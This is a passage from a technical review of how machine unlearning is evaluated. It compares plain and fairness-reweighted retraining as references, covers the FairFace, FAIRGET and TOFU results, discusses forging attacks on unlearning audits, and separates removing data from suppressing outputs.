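1. They ran the entry's unlearning method 512 times from one original model and compared the results with 512 retrained models.
2. For each removed photograph, they recorded how much probability every model gave to the correct age group. This produced 512 numbers for each kind of model.
3. They tried many simple rules for telling the two sets of numbers apart, each based on one or two cut-offs.
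4. They converted the error rates of the most successful rule into an estimate of $\varepsilon$ for that photograph.
5. They gave each photograph points that halved with every further 0.5 of $\varepsilon$, and averaged the points over the forget set.
6. They multiplied this average by the unlearned models' retained accuracy and test accuracy, each as a fraction of the retrained models' accuracy.

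The fourth step works because a small $\varepsilon$ makes it impossible for any rule to have low error rates in both directions. If FPR is the share of unlearned models that a rule takes for retrained ones, and FNR the share of retrained models that it takes for unlearned ones, the estimate is

$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \max\left\{ \ln\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{FNR}},\; \ln\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FNR}}{\mathrm{FPR}} \right\}.$$

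When $\delta$ is negligible, a rule that guesses by coin toss has both error rates at 0.5, which gives $\hat{\varepsilon} = 0$. A rule with both error rates at 0.1 gives $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. A low estimate shows only that the rules tested failed to separate the models well, since a better rule might succeed.

In a fuller analysis after the competition, several top entries beat established methods, including SalUn and SCRUB. Most entries first damaged the model, for instance by resetting some layers or adding noise, and then repaired it on the retained set. The entry with the best forgetting score removed 99% of the network's weights and lost the most accuracy.

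One result supports the view that an excess is a sign of incomplete forgetting. Fine-tuning on the retained set left forget accuracy at 93.6%, versus 85.6% for retraining, and had the lowest forgetting score of all the methods compared. But some methods with similar gaps in forget accuracy had very different forgetting scores, so Triantafillou and colleagues consider the gap a poor substitute for the full test.

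The competition provides less evidence about minority groups. The forget set came from only two of the ten age classes, with the great majority from the most common one. The forgetting score also covers only the removed photographs, so an entry could have kept extra skill on unseen people without losing points.

### Who relies on the retraining standard

Retraining remains the usual reference in recent work on classifiers. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) calls a model retrained on the retained set the "gold standard", and *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* (2026) calls it the "audit-friendly target". *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) describes comparison with retraining as common practice for privacy, but proposes a test that does not use that comparison.

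Practice varies more for language models, where retraining can take far too much computation. Yoon and colleagues reviewed four benchmarks. TOFU compares the probabilities that unlearned and retrained models give to right and wrong answers. MUSE uses a retrained model to measure privacy leakage, but for memorised text it simply treats a lower score as better. RWKU and WMDP have no retrained reference, and Yoon and colleagues say these two benchmarks measure suppression of knowledge or abilities instead. Some later papers use TOFU but leave out the comparison with a retrained model, so a method that refuses every question can score well.

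Yoon and colleagues say that instead of retraining a large model, a developer can use a stand-in, such as the last version saved before the forget set entered training, and state what it fails to capture. They also address the objection that a retrained model may not be what people want, because it can invent answers to questions about the missing data. They expect this when information is removed, and think a developer who wants different behaviour should state it as a separate goal.

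### What follows from a mismatch

The definition supports a narrower conclusion than this view. If unlearning is exact, every score, including group test accuracy, has the same distribution for unlearned and retrained models. A reliable difference in group test accuracy therefore proves that the unlearning was not exact. Three runs of each method, as in the FairFace experiment, are few for establishing such a difference, because retrained models also vary from run to run.

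Matching a retrained model on one score is weak evidence of complete forgetting. Two models can have the same accuracy on a group but get different people right or differ in their confidence. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports that unlearned models whose outputs suggest successful forgetting often still differ from retrained models in their internal representations.

A mismatch alone is also not enough to determine its cause. Reweighted retraining scored almost 17 points higher than plain retraining on African Americans aged 20 to 29, so it would very probably fail the $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ test there with plain retraining as the reference. Yet reweighted retraining uses only one kind of information from the forget set, the number of images that each group lost.

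A defender of the view can reply that SCRUB, unlike reweighted retraining, starts from the original model, so residual influence is the natural first explanation. A developer who claims to have deleted someone's data should also have to explain any excess over retraining, since the person who asked for deletion cannot inspect the model. But SCRUB differs from plain retraining in other ways that could raise accuracy on a group. It has a different training objective, and its ten epochs follow the original model's thirty, which gives the network extra training on the retained photographs.

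## The view that retraining should be adjusted to protect groups

SCRUB's extra accuracy counts as a fault only if plain retraining is the right target. De Min and colleagues compare methods with plain retraining to judge whether they have forgotten, but they define the task as removing the forget set's influence while keeping the original model's accuracy on every group. Plain retraining often lowers accuracy on some groups, so a method that matched it perfectly would too.

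### Who bears the cost of a deletion

De Min and colleagues illustrate the harm with a recommendation system that many young men ask to leave. The recommendations then get worse for the young men who stay, perhaps so much that the system becomes useless to them.

Such losses could compound. Someone who notices that a model has become worse for people like them has one more reason to withdraw, and each withdrawal shrinks the group further. Cianfarani and Cohen call deletion requests "adaptive" when people can see the effects of earlier deletions before they decide, and "collective" when people coordinate, as when an authors' guild votes to withdraw all its members' novels. They model a worst case in which the requesters want to damage the model, and don't study this feedback effect. In image classification, their requesters did clearly more damage than random deletions.

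Plain retraining can also make a model less fair. The equal opportunity difference measures the gap in how often a model recognises true cases in two groups, such as blond men and blond women. In De Min and colleagues' tests at an unlearning ratio of 0.5, plain retraining widened this difference from 45.3 to 51.0 points on CelebA and from 7.6 to 17.9 on FairFace.

The harm depends on whose data is deleted and on how the developer trains. In *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained small neural networks on three tables of personal data to predict income, the loss of bank customers and reoffending. Deletions spread evenly over the data hardly changed fairness. When the deletions were uneven, the fairest results came from SISA, an exact method that splits the data among sub-models. Retraining a single network, which is also exact, gave less fair results. Methods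 that remove the data completely can therefore affect groups differently, and a developer can look for one that harms them less.

### The reweighting formula

De Min and colleagues' adjustment changes only how often training draws each retained image. Let $\nu_{tr}(g)$ be the number of images of group $g$ in the original training data and $\nu_r(g)$ the number in the retained set. Each group gets the weight

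$$\alpha_g = \frac{\nu_{tr}(g)}{\nu_r(g)},$$

and training draws image $i$, from group $g_i$, with probability

$$P(x_i) = \frac{\alpha_{g_i}}{\sum_{j \in D_r} \alpha_{g_j}} .$$

A group with $\nu_r(g)$ retained images adds $\nu_r(g)\,\alpha_g = \nu_{tr}(g)$ to the sum in the denominator, so the sum equals the size of the original training set. Every group therefore makes up the same share of the draws as it did before the deletion.

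In Waterbirds, removing 28 of the 56 images of waterbirds on land gives the remaining 28 a weight of 2, so they again account for 56 draws in every 4,795, or about 1.2%. After a 90% removal, the weight of the six remaining images rises to about 9.3, which is why overfitting is suspected. If a whole group is removed, $\nu_r(g)$ is zero and the weight is undefined.

Reweighted retraining is an attractive compromise because the formula uses only group counts, so it can help a group without keeping anything the model learned from an individual photograph. On CelebA and FairFace at a ratio of 0.5, it brought the equal opportunity difference back to 44.6 and 7.6 points, almost exactly the original values.

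Reweighting doesn't protect every group in every test, though. De Min and colleagues also report the lowest accuracy among the 63 groups in FairFace, which was 9.4% for the original model, 8.3% after plain retraining and 6.1% after reweighted retraining. These figures may rest on very few test photographs, so the decline could be chance, but they give no sign that reweighting helped the worst-served group.

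### Why De Min and colleagues rejected group-DRO

Restoring a group's old share is a modest aim. Group-DRO, an established training method for fairness, has a more ambitious one. During training it keeps raising the penalty for mistakes on the groups that the model serves worst, and so approaches the goal

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta),$$

where $L_g$ is the average loss on group $g$. De Min and colleagues tried retraining with it on the retained set, which would have given them a different reference.

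On CelebA, at a ratio of 0.5, the retrained model's forget accuracy was 67.4%, compared with 41.9% for the original model. On Waterbirds it was 89.3%, compared with 84.5%. De Min and colleagues object that such a reference makes unlearning hard to judge. If a model got 70% of the forget set right before unlearning and 80% afterwards, 80% might be a perfect score with group-DRO as the reference, yet few people would conclude from that increase that the model had forgotten anything.

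They had practical objections to group-DRO too. On FairFace, which has many groups, the method lowered test accuracy by 5.8 points and accuracy on African Americans aged 20 to 29 by 13.8 points. It also needs tuning, whereas reweighted retraining worked with the original model's settings.

The objection about forget accuracy concerns convenience. The model retrained with group-DRO never trained on the forget set, so none of its 67.4% accuracy on that set can come from memory of those photographs. It had become much better at recognising blond men in general, scoring 63.1% on unseen ones against the original model's 40.6%. Reweighted retraining can also produce a higher forget accuracy than the original model's, though by a smaller margin. At a ratio of 0.1 on CelebA, its forget accuracy was 44.4%, against 44.0% for the original.

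De Min and colleagues chose reweighted retraining because, of the three kinds of retraining, it stayed closest to the original model in test accuracy, group test accuracy and equalized odds. Protecting a group therefore means restoring the accuracy it had before the deletion. For blond men that was about 41%, although training on the retained photographs with group-DRO had given over 60%. A critic concerned with fairness could reasonably ask why the original model should be the standard.

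### MIU's three terms

Reweighted retraining costs as much as any other retraining, so De Min and colleagues also propose an approximate method, MIU (Mutual Information-aware Machine Unlearning). Write $\omega(D_r)$ for the retained set with reweighted sampling. MIU minimises

$$L_r(\omega(D_r)) + \mathcal{M}(D_f) + \lambda\, L_c(\omega(D_r)).$$

The retaining term $L_r$ is the ordinary classification loss on the retained images.

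The unlearning term $\mathcal{M}(D_f)$ concerns the network's features, the list of numbers it computes for an image just before the final classification layer. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and it is zero when the two are independent. MIU estimates the mutual information between the features $z$ and the group $g$ with a small helper network $T$:

$$\mathcal{M}(D) = \mathbb{E}\big[T(z, g)\big] - \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{T(z, \bar g)}\big].$$

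The first average pairs each image with its true group, and the second pairs it with a mismatched group $\bar g$. The helper network learns to give true pairs high scores and mismatched pairs low ones, which it can do only if the features reveal the group. MIU then changes the main network so that the helper does badly on the forget set. A group combines a label with a protected attribute, so on FairFace the features should lose information about both age band and ethnicity.

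In the main tests, the forget set contains only one group, so the true mutual information is zero whatever the features look like. The published pseudocode avoids this by fitting the helper on the whole training set and picking the mismatched group at random from all groups. In practice, the term makes the removed images harder to recognise as members of their group.

The calibration term $L_c$ has the opposite effect. It penalises the squared difference between the helper network's scores for the retained images under the new model and its scores for them under a frozen copy of the original. This is meant to keep the relation between features and groups as it was before unlearning. The weight $\lambda$, which De Min and colleagues set between 1 and 10, controls the strength of the penalty.

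Calibration is a riskier way to protect a group than reweighting. The original model learned how features relate to groups partly from the forget set, so a new model that matches it could relearn some of what the unlearning term removed. Reweighting avoids this risk because it uses group counts.

### How the reference changes the ranking

The choice between plain and reweighted retraining can determine which method looks best. For example, in De Min and colleagues' FairFace test at a ratio of 0.9, L1-sparse had the highest average gap score and SalUn the lowest when methods without reweighting were compared with reweighted retraining.

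Their appendix also gives plain retraining's results, from which anyone can recompute the scores. Plain retraining had 67.3% retained accuracy, 38.5% forget accuracy, 56.0% test accuracy, 2.7% membership-inference efficacy, an equalized odds score of 23.1 and 37.1% group test accuracy. SalUn's forget accuracy was 46.5%, a difference of 8.0 points. Its six differences add up to 27.4, so

$$100 - \frac{1.6 + 8.0 + 2.1 + 2.2 + 7.8 + 5.7}{6} \approx 95.4 .$$

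The table gives the differences from plain retraining for all four methods, in points, followed by the two scores.

| Method | Retained accuracy | Forget accuracy | Test accuracy | Membership-inference efficacy | Equalized odds | Group test accuracy | Score against plain retraining | Reported score against reweighted retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 1.6 | 8.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 7.8 | 5.7 | 95.4 | 95.2 |
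| SCRUB | 7.1 | 14.2 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 7.5 | 11.6 | 92.8 | 95.7 |
| L1-sparse | 2.8 | 18.6 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 10.1 | 13.9 | 91.9 | 97.7 |
| MIU | 0.9 | 25.9 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 12.7 | 19.7 | 89.7 | 97.0 |

SalUn rises from last place to first, and MIU falls from second place to last. The recomputed scores are slightly too high because they compare averages over the three runs. The same calculation against reweighted retraining gives SCRUB 96.6 instead of the reported 95.7, the largest discrepancy of the four. SalUn's 2.6-point lead over SCRUB is probably too large to be explained by this overestimate.

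The two references barely differ on three of the metrics. On the other three, they are 15.1 points apart in forget accuracy, 11.2 in equalized odds and 16.8 in group test accuracy. These three all depend heavily on the model's tendency to place African American faces in the 20–29 band, and they make up half of the average gap score. A method that shares this tendency with the reference therefore scores better on all three.

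An odd consequence appears when plain retraining itself gets a score against the reweighted reference:

$$100 - \frac{0.2 + 15.1 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 11.2 + 16.8}{6} \approx 92.5 .$$

That is lower than the reported score of every approximate method in the table, even though plain retraining is certain to leave no residual influence. A method can score high against reweighted retraining by preserving group accuracy, so a high score is poor evidence of forgetting.

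The choice of reference also changes the ranking on CelebA and FairFace. On CelebA at a ratio of 0.9, MIU scores highest against reweighted retraining (98.1) and SalUn lowest (94.6), but against plain retraining SalUn scores highest (about 99.0) and MIU lowest (about 95.4). On FairFace at 0.5, L1-sparse and MIU have the two highest reported scores but would have the two lowest against plain retraining. On Waterbirds at 0.9, the recomputed scores are all within a point of each other, which is too close to rank the methods.

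### Two explanations for the same high forget accuracy

De Min and colleagues score methods against reweighted retraining but use plain retraining as the reference when they look for signs of incomplete forgetting. On FairFace at a ratio of 0.5, they saw "partial scrubbing" in SalUn (66.6%) and SCRUB (65.4%) because both exceeded plain retraining's 57.8%. Reweighted retraining reached 69.3% in the same test, so by that standard both methods forgot too much.

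They defend MIU by arguing that its high forget accuracy comes from protecting the group. Their evidence is an ablation, a test that removes one component at a time. With only the retaining and unlearning terms, MIU's forget accuracy was 63.1% and its group test accuracy was 59.2%. Adding the calibration term raised these to 74.7% and 66.1%.

The ablation shows which term raised the two scores, but not whether the gain is memory of the removed people. Calibrating towards a model that trained on them could plausibly restore some of that memory. L1-sparse had almost the same forget accuracy but was given a less favourable explanation. Unlike L1-sparse, MIU has an explicit unlearning term, but a person who asked for deletion is affected by the finished model, whichever terms produced it. A consistent rule would treat both results as unexplained until another test separates memory of the removed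 people from general skill on their group.

### High group accuracy without the forget set

The best evidence for adjusting the reference comes from the FairFace test at 0.9. Reweighted retraining scored 53.9% on unseen African Americans aged 20 to 29, which was higher than SCRUB's 48.7% and also higher than plain retraining. High test accuracy on a group therefore can't by itself prove that the removed data still influences a model. A rule that treats any excess over plain retraining as incomplete forgetting would wrongly flag the reweighted model, which never trained on the removed photographs.

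Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Learn, Yet Hard to Forget*, describe another way accuracy can rise without memory. They studied models that rely on misleading cues, such as the background in Waterbirds images. When a developer tries to make such a model forget a class, the model may unlearn the cue instead, and its accuracy on that class can go up.

There is still a good argument for suspecting SCRUB. It had no reweighting in this test, so it drew the group's few remaining photographs as rarely as plain retraining did, yet it scored 11.6 points higher than plain retraining's 37.1%. Those extra points didn't come from restoring the group's share of the training samples.

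De Min and colleagues also ran every method with reweighting, which allows a comparison on equal terms. SCRUB then scored 64.4% on the group, 10.5 points above reweighted retraining, while MIU was 9.6 points above reweighted retraining, SalUn 8.9 and L1-sparse 15.9. L1-sparse's 69.8% slightly exceeded the original model's 69.0%, although nine tenths of the group's photographs had been removed. Changing the reference in this test raises the reference accuracy by almost 17 points, but the approximate methods exceed the new reference by about as much as SCRUB exceeded the old one.

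This isn't a general pattern. On CelebA at the same ratio, reweighted retraining scored 35.9% on blond men. With reweighting, SCRUB (39.3%) and SalUn (36.9%) scored higher, while MIU (34.3%) and L1-sparse (33.1%) scored lower. The comparison would matter most for the two small FairFace groups on which SCRUB scored 56.25%, but nobody has published reweighted retraining results for them.

### FAIRGET and a reference in two parts

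In *Unlearning Under Imbalance*, Orsingher, De Min and colleagues (2026) present a newer benchmark, FAIRGET, that tests forgetting and fairness separately. It contains 4,000 fictitious people, with 40,000 generated photographs and about 225,000 questions and answers. The researchers use half of these people to train a language model that also accepts images, then remove some of those people, such as half of the men with right-wing politics. They use the other 2,000 people only to test fairness.

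Their fairness measure is demographic parity, the difference between how often the model gives a certain answer for one group and for everyone else. For instance, the model might call men right-wing more often than women. Plain retraining increased this difference from 4.25 to 30.42 points in the test on right-wing men with the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and by between 12 and 15 points in the three other tests in the main paper. These increases are stronger evidence of harm than the accuracy losses on CelebA, because the people in the fairness test were not in the training data and the designers had balanced the data beforehand.

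The FAIRGET reference uses the retrained model's results as targets on five measures of forgetting and retained knowledge, and sets the target for demographic disparity at zero. A method's average gap is its mean difference from these six targets, so lower is better. Plain retraining differs from the reference only in its disparity of 30.42, so its average gap is $30.42/6 \approx 5.1$. The best of the nine approximate methods in that test was MIU with 8.14, followed by FAUN, a method from the same paper, with 8.72. Plain retraining therefore scores better than every approximate method under this reference, which it does not under De Min and colleagues' reference.

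Averaging can still hide incomplete forgetting. After FAUN, the model answered 34.8% of the questions about removed people correctly, about twice the retrained model's 17.2%. FAUN's disparity of only 0.18 offset much of this difference in the average. If the target for disparity were the retrained model's 30.42, FAUN's gap would grow to about 13.7 and FAUN would drop from second place to fourth.

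A target of zero disparity also has weaknesses, because a model can reach it by performing badly for every group. In the test on adults with low net worth, a method that trains the model to say "I don't know" had a disparity of 0.04 but answered only 16.6% of questions about retained people correctly, compared with 66.3% after retraining. Zero is also a sensible target for Orsingher and colleagues' fictitious population only because they balanced it. In CelebA, more women than men are blond, so even a perfect classifier would show a disparity.

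MIU and reweighted retraining both require the developer to know each person's group. Orsingher and colleagues call this requirement highly impractical. It also means the developer must hold sensitive information, such as ethnicity, to handle a privacy request. FAUN avoids the requirement by estimating the dominant group from the model's average internal response to the forget set.

### When the harm moves to another group

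Group test accuracy measures only the group that lost data, but unlearning can also change results for related groups. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) describes, as an example, a model that forgets toxic statements about a minority and then behaves differently on harmless statements about the same people. Effects also vary within a forget set. *FaLW* (2026) finds that when some classes dominate the removed data and others are rare, unlearning methods forget some examples too much and others too little. An average over the forget set can hide these differences.

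*Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* (Haruna, Dauda and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest shift. The study used CLIP, a model that matches images to descriptions, to sort CelebA faces into young women, old women, young men and old men. Erasing the description "young woman" raised accuracy on old women by 61 to 71 points across three versions of CLIP, while accuracy on young men changed by less than one point. CLIP had apparently been labelling many old women as young, and without that label it classified them as old, along with many of the young women.

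Haruna and colleagues removed an answer rather than training data and had no retrained model for comparison, so their result is only an analogy for a deletion request. It suggests that a change that produces a large gain for one group can also cause a new error on another. A developer who adjusts retraining for the group that requested deletion should also check the remaining groups.

### Fairness in the original training

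Much of the dispute over references disappears if the developer builds fairness into the original model. Oesterling, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Machine Unlearning*, add a fairness penalty to the ordinary loss from the start. For two groups $a$ and $b$ with $n_a$ and $n_b$ members, the penalty is

$$F(\theta) = \Bigg(\frac{1}{n_a n_b}\sum_{(i,j) \in Q} (s_i - s_j)\Bigg)^{2} .$$

Here $s_i$ is the model's raw score for person $i$, and $Q$ is the set of all pairs of people with the same true label, one from each group. The penalty grows when one group tends to get higher scores.

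The penalty complicates unlearning because each person appears in many pairs. Many earlier methods remove only the person's own loss, which leaves their effect on those pairs in place. Oesterling and colleagues correct for the pairs in a single weight update and add random noise to the training loss. They prove that the result meets an $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ guarantee relative to retraining with the same fair loss. In their experiments, the updated model stayed close to fair retraining in accuracy and fairness, including when the deletions came mainly from a minority or a majority group.

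*Machine Unlearning for Federated Socially Fair k-Means Clustering* (2026) applies the same principle to clustering patients across several hospitals without pooling their records. After a deletion, the model should be exactly what fair training on the remaining records would have produced. Each group's records have a total weight of one, so if half of a group's records are deleted, the weight of each remaining record in that group doubles. Reweighted retraining has the same effect, but here the reweighting is part of the original training procedure.

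De Min and colleagues could in principle do this too. If a developer fixed the group shares before training and always sampled to match them, reweighted retraining would be the same as plain retraining with that procedure, and the reference would be the same under both views.

Oesterling and colleagues' proof requires a convex loss, so it covers simple models such as logistic regression but not deep networks such as ResNet-18. Their solution also comes too late if the developer trained the original model without any fairness measure. Switching to reweighted retraining after deletion requests arrive changes both the data and the training procedure. An unlearning method's distance from the retrained model then reflects both what the method failed to forget and the difference in how the two models treat the groups.

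## The view that matching a retrained model is not enough

The two views so far both take retraining as the standard and disagree about how a developer should do it. Other researchers doubt that matching any retrained model is enough, for three reasons. A retrained model can still produce what someone wanted removed. Nobody can tell from finished weights which data produced them. And some purposes for removing data require something that retraining doesn't provide.

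### What the retained data can still teach

TOFU, a benchmark for language models, consists of questions and answers about invented authors, so a model should know about them only from the benchmark's text. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each of 200 authors. They trained Phi-1.5, a small language model that predates TOFU, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions and tested it on others. Accuracy on the held-out questions rose clearly, even though facts about one invented person imply nothing about another.

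The model must have learned something that the questions have in common. It may just have become better at multiple-choice questions, or the right answers may have similar wording. The finding depends on keeping all ten questions about an author on the same side of the split, because 500 training questions drawn at random would cover about 94% of the authors. Feng and colleagues describe the people as distinct and conclude that TOFU's retained and forget sets are not independent. A model retrained without certain authors may therefore do better on questions about them than a model that was never trained on TOFU.

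A model retrained from scratch can also reproduce text that was deleted from its training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on about 34 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. They then looked for 50-token passages whose second half a model reproduced exactly when given the first half. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model did this for about 152,000 passages. They deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch, which still completed up to 40% of the passages word for word.

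Near copies explain most of this. One genealogy website, for example, uses the same sentences for every surname, so deleting the page for one family leaves the wording on hundreds of others. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated the experiment on another language model, found memorised passages especially in software licences and other boilerplate. When Liu and colleagues deleted any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a memorised passage, the 40% fell to about 1%. But this filter removed about 31% of the training data, while deleting only the exact copies removed 0.05%.

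A model can reveal facts about a person even if it was never trained on that person's data. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, imagine a developer who retrains a model without one person's records. The model has still learned from the records of similar people. If a user types in the person's address and other public details, the model may correctly infer that the person has an illness.

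Defenders of the retraining standard can reply that the remaining knowledge comes from data nobody asked to withdraw, not from the forget set. If near copies remain, the forget set may have been too narrow, since someone who wants a paragraph removed probably wants slightly altered versions removed too. This reply is sound, but the developer still has to decide how similar a text must be to belong in the forget set, and retraining doesn't provide that threshold.

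These findings lend some support to the idea that SCRUB's extra training on the retained photographs raised its accuracy on the two FairFace minority groups. If training on retained questions can help a model with unseen authors, training on retained faces could help it with unseen older people. Nobody has measured how many of the 25 points this might explain.

### What an earlier version gives away

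Retraining a model without certain data doesn't remove copies of the original model that others already have. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) studied outsiders who have access to both models, for instance because the developer published the original weights and people downloaded them. They fine-tuned each pretrained language model twice from the same starting point, once on a full dataset and once with a tenth of the data removed. An outsider could recover more of the removed text by comparing the two versions than by using the original model alone.

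The table shows how many of the removed passages each source let an outsider complete exactly, given the first half, on the benchmark MUSE.

| Language model | Retrained model alone | Original model alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |

The retrained model alone reveals almost nothing about the deleted data, but comparing it with the original model indicates what was removed. Deletion can therefore leave a person more exposed than before.

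The title *Breaking the Gold Standard* claims more than these figures support, because the leak depends on access to the original model. The conference version, *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*, describes the finding more narrowly, as a risk when the models from before and after unlearning are both exposed. An approximate method that matched retraining perfectly would carry the same risk, so the result doesn't help decide which method forgets best, but it shows that matching a retrained model can't guarantee privacy once the original is public. Wu and colleagues ask evaluators to consider outsiders who have kept an earlier version of the model.

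Group accuracy could leak information in a similar way. In the FairFace test at a ratio of 0.9, plain retraining nearly halved accuracy on African Americans aged 20 to 29 but hardly changed accuracy over the whole test set. Anyone able to test the model before and after retraining could guess which group's photographs the developer had removed. An unlearning method that kept the group's accuracy steady would hide this, so the extra accuracy that suggests incomplete forgetting could also give the group some protection.

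### Why finished weights cannot prove forgetting

A developer who claims to have retrained a model may have done nothing. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that inspecting the weights can't show whether the developer retrained the model, because training can reach the same weights with or without a given example.

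The reason lies in how networks are usually trained. Each step takes a batch of $b$ examples, computes the gradient of the loss for each one, and moves the weights $w$ according to the average:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} \nabla_w\, \ell(w_t; x_i),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The individual gradients affect the result only through their average. Suppose a network has a single weight, and a batch contains two examples with gradients 2 and 6. The average is 4. Two other examples with gradients 3 and 5 would move the weight to exactly the same place. If someone asks for the deletion of the example with gradient 6, the developer can claim to have used the other pair.

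By making such a swap at every step that used the example, the developer obtains a training log that omits the example but ends in the original weights. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They compare it to building a Lego castle from borrowed bricks. If two friends own identical bricks, nobody can tell from the finished castle whose brick was used. If unlearning is defined only by the weights, the untouched original model would then count as successfully unlearned.

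Real networks have far too many weights for an exact match to be easy to find. But an auditor who repeats a training step on different hardware gets slightly different rounding errors, so the audit has to tolerate small discrepancies. Large batches make near matches likely. Let $\mu$ be the average update over all the examples that the data source could supply, $\sigma^2$ the total variance of the update from a single example, and $\bar g_b$ the update from a random batch of size $b$. Then for any distance $r$,

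$$\Pr\big(\lVert \bar g_b - \mu \rVert \ge r\big) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{b\,r^2}.$$

Doubling the batch size halves this bound. Two large batches will therefore usually both be close to $\mu$ and to each other, so one can replace the other. On a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, Thudi and colleagues found substitutes for batches of 1,000 images that reproduced single training steps with an error of about one millionth.

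They conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure that produced the weights, and that a developer can support a claim of unlearning only by letting others check that procedure.

### How practical forging is

Later work suggests that an auditor could catch the known forgeries. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024), Suliman, Halimi and colleagues measured the ordinary rounding discrepancies for several kinds of network. The errors left by existing forging methods were often several orders of magnitude larger, so an auditor who sets the tolerance near the ordinary discrepancies would reject the forgeries. Suliman and colleagues also suspect that finding an exact substitute made of valid images and labels may be computationally infeasible, even for simple models. According to *The Measure of Deception* (2025), the chance of drawing a forging example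 at random is vanishingly small unless somebody engineers the data.

This makes fraud harder but doesn't change the main conclusion. The auditor in these studies checks a log of the training steps and the data used in each, and the finished weights don't contain that log. The audit also requires that the developer can't falsify the log. Thudi and colleagues suggest cryptographic proofs that a computation took place, but they warn that a developer could correctly compute a step on a forged batch, so an audit would also need controls on where the data came from. *zkUnlearner* (2025) combines proofs of this kind, which can keep the data private, with defences against two published ways of finding substitute batches.

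The formal $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ definition is less vulnerable than a comparison of two sets of weights, because it compares the outcomes of two procedures over many runs. Thudi and colleagues reply that a developer could rig the choice of batches until even the distribution of outcomes matched. But that would change the training procedure, which the definition holds fixed. In practice, though, an auditor seldom has retrained models to compare with. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) therefore calls definitions based on retraining "generally not auditable" and proposes a test of statistical independence instead.

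Thudi and colleagues also apply their argument to fairness and accuracy. They say that unless the training process rules out forging, nobody can attribute a model's unfairness or good performance to particular data. This is another reason SCRUB's group accuracy alone can't prove whether the removed photographs still influence the model.

Forging is not a realistic worry in the FairFace experiment, since De Min and colleagues did the training themselves and had no reason to deceive anyone. Their procedures are known, and these matter more than the scores if unlearning is a property of the procedure. On that view, plain retraining and reweighted retraining both qualify as unlearning at any level of group accuracy. SCRUB has no guarantee about what it removes, so it would not qualify even if it had scored the same as plain retraining. Its high score is at most an indication of how much influence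 remains.

### Removing data and suppressing outputs

Bogen and colleagues, a group of computer scientists, lawyers and policy researchers, point out that people use "unlearning" for two goals. Removal means that certain data has no effect on the model's weights, which a developer can guarantee by retraining without it. Suppression means that certain content doesn't appear in the outputs. A developer can pursue it by training the model further or by adding a filter that blocks some answers. Most unlearning methods for generative AI aim at suppression.

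Removing images from a model's training data doesn't guarantee that the model won't generate similar ones. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, so its training data contained no unlicensed official images of Mickey Mouse. It did contain people's own photographs, such as snapshots from Disney World. Bogen and colleagues show its output for the prompt "Mickey Mouse", which resembles the character closely enough that a court might object.

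Suppressing outputs doesn't remove information either, and it can even prevent removal. A filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to recognise Spiderman, so the system as a whole must keep information about the character. Likewise, a developer who wants to block statements about a particular person may have to store the facts that the person wanted deleted.

The law sometimes requires suppressing information without requiring its deletion. In 2019 the EU's highest court ruled on requests to remove personal information from Google's search results. As Bogen and colleagues describe the ruling, Google had to keep the information out of its results in EU countries but did not necessarily have to delete the underlying data. Filtering a model's outputs would not satisfy the request of a person who withdraws consent to training.

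### Which purposes retraining serves

Retraining suits a privacy request best when the complaint is that a developer used somebody's data without permission. Bogen and colleagues say it may not matter then that the model can still infer things about the person, as long as it does so from data used with proper consent. The developer still has to find the data and decide what the request covers. A request to remove someone's photographs, for example, might include family pictures or pictures in which the person stands in the background. If the complaint is about what the model reveals, retraining may not help, as the example of the inferred illness shows.

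For correcting bad data, the value of retraining depends on how much of the bad data the developer has found. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, separate two reference points. Let $B$ be all the training examples that carry an unwanted pattern, and let the forget set $D_f$ be the part of $B$ that the developer has identified. Write $\mathcal{A}(S)$ for the result of training on a dataset $S$. The two references are

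$$\mathcal{A}(D \setminus D_f) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathcal{A}(D \setminus B).$$

Unlearning can be judged against plain retraining or against a model that was never trained on the pattern. The two are equivalent when the developer has found every bad example. But suppose an attacker planted 1,000 mislabelled images and the developer found 300. Plain retraining would still use the other 700 and would probably learn the attacker's pattern again, so a method that matched it perfectly would leave the problem in place. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments in which methods designed to imitate plain retraining failed badly when only part of the corrupted data was known.

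The two goals can also require very different changes to a model for the same forget set. If the model never memorised the examples in $D_f$ and the remaining training data contains many similar ones, retraining without them would barely change the model, so the right response to a deletion request is to leave it almost as it is. Removing the whole pattern would require changing the model a great deal.

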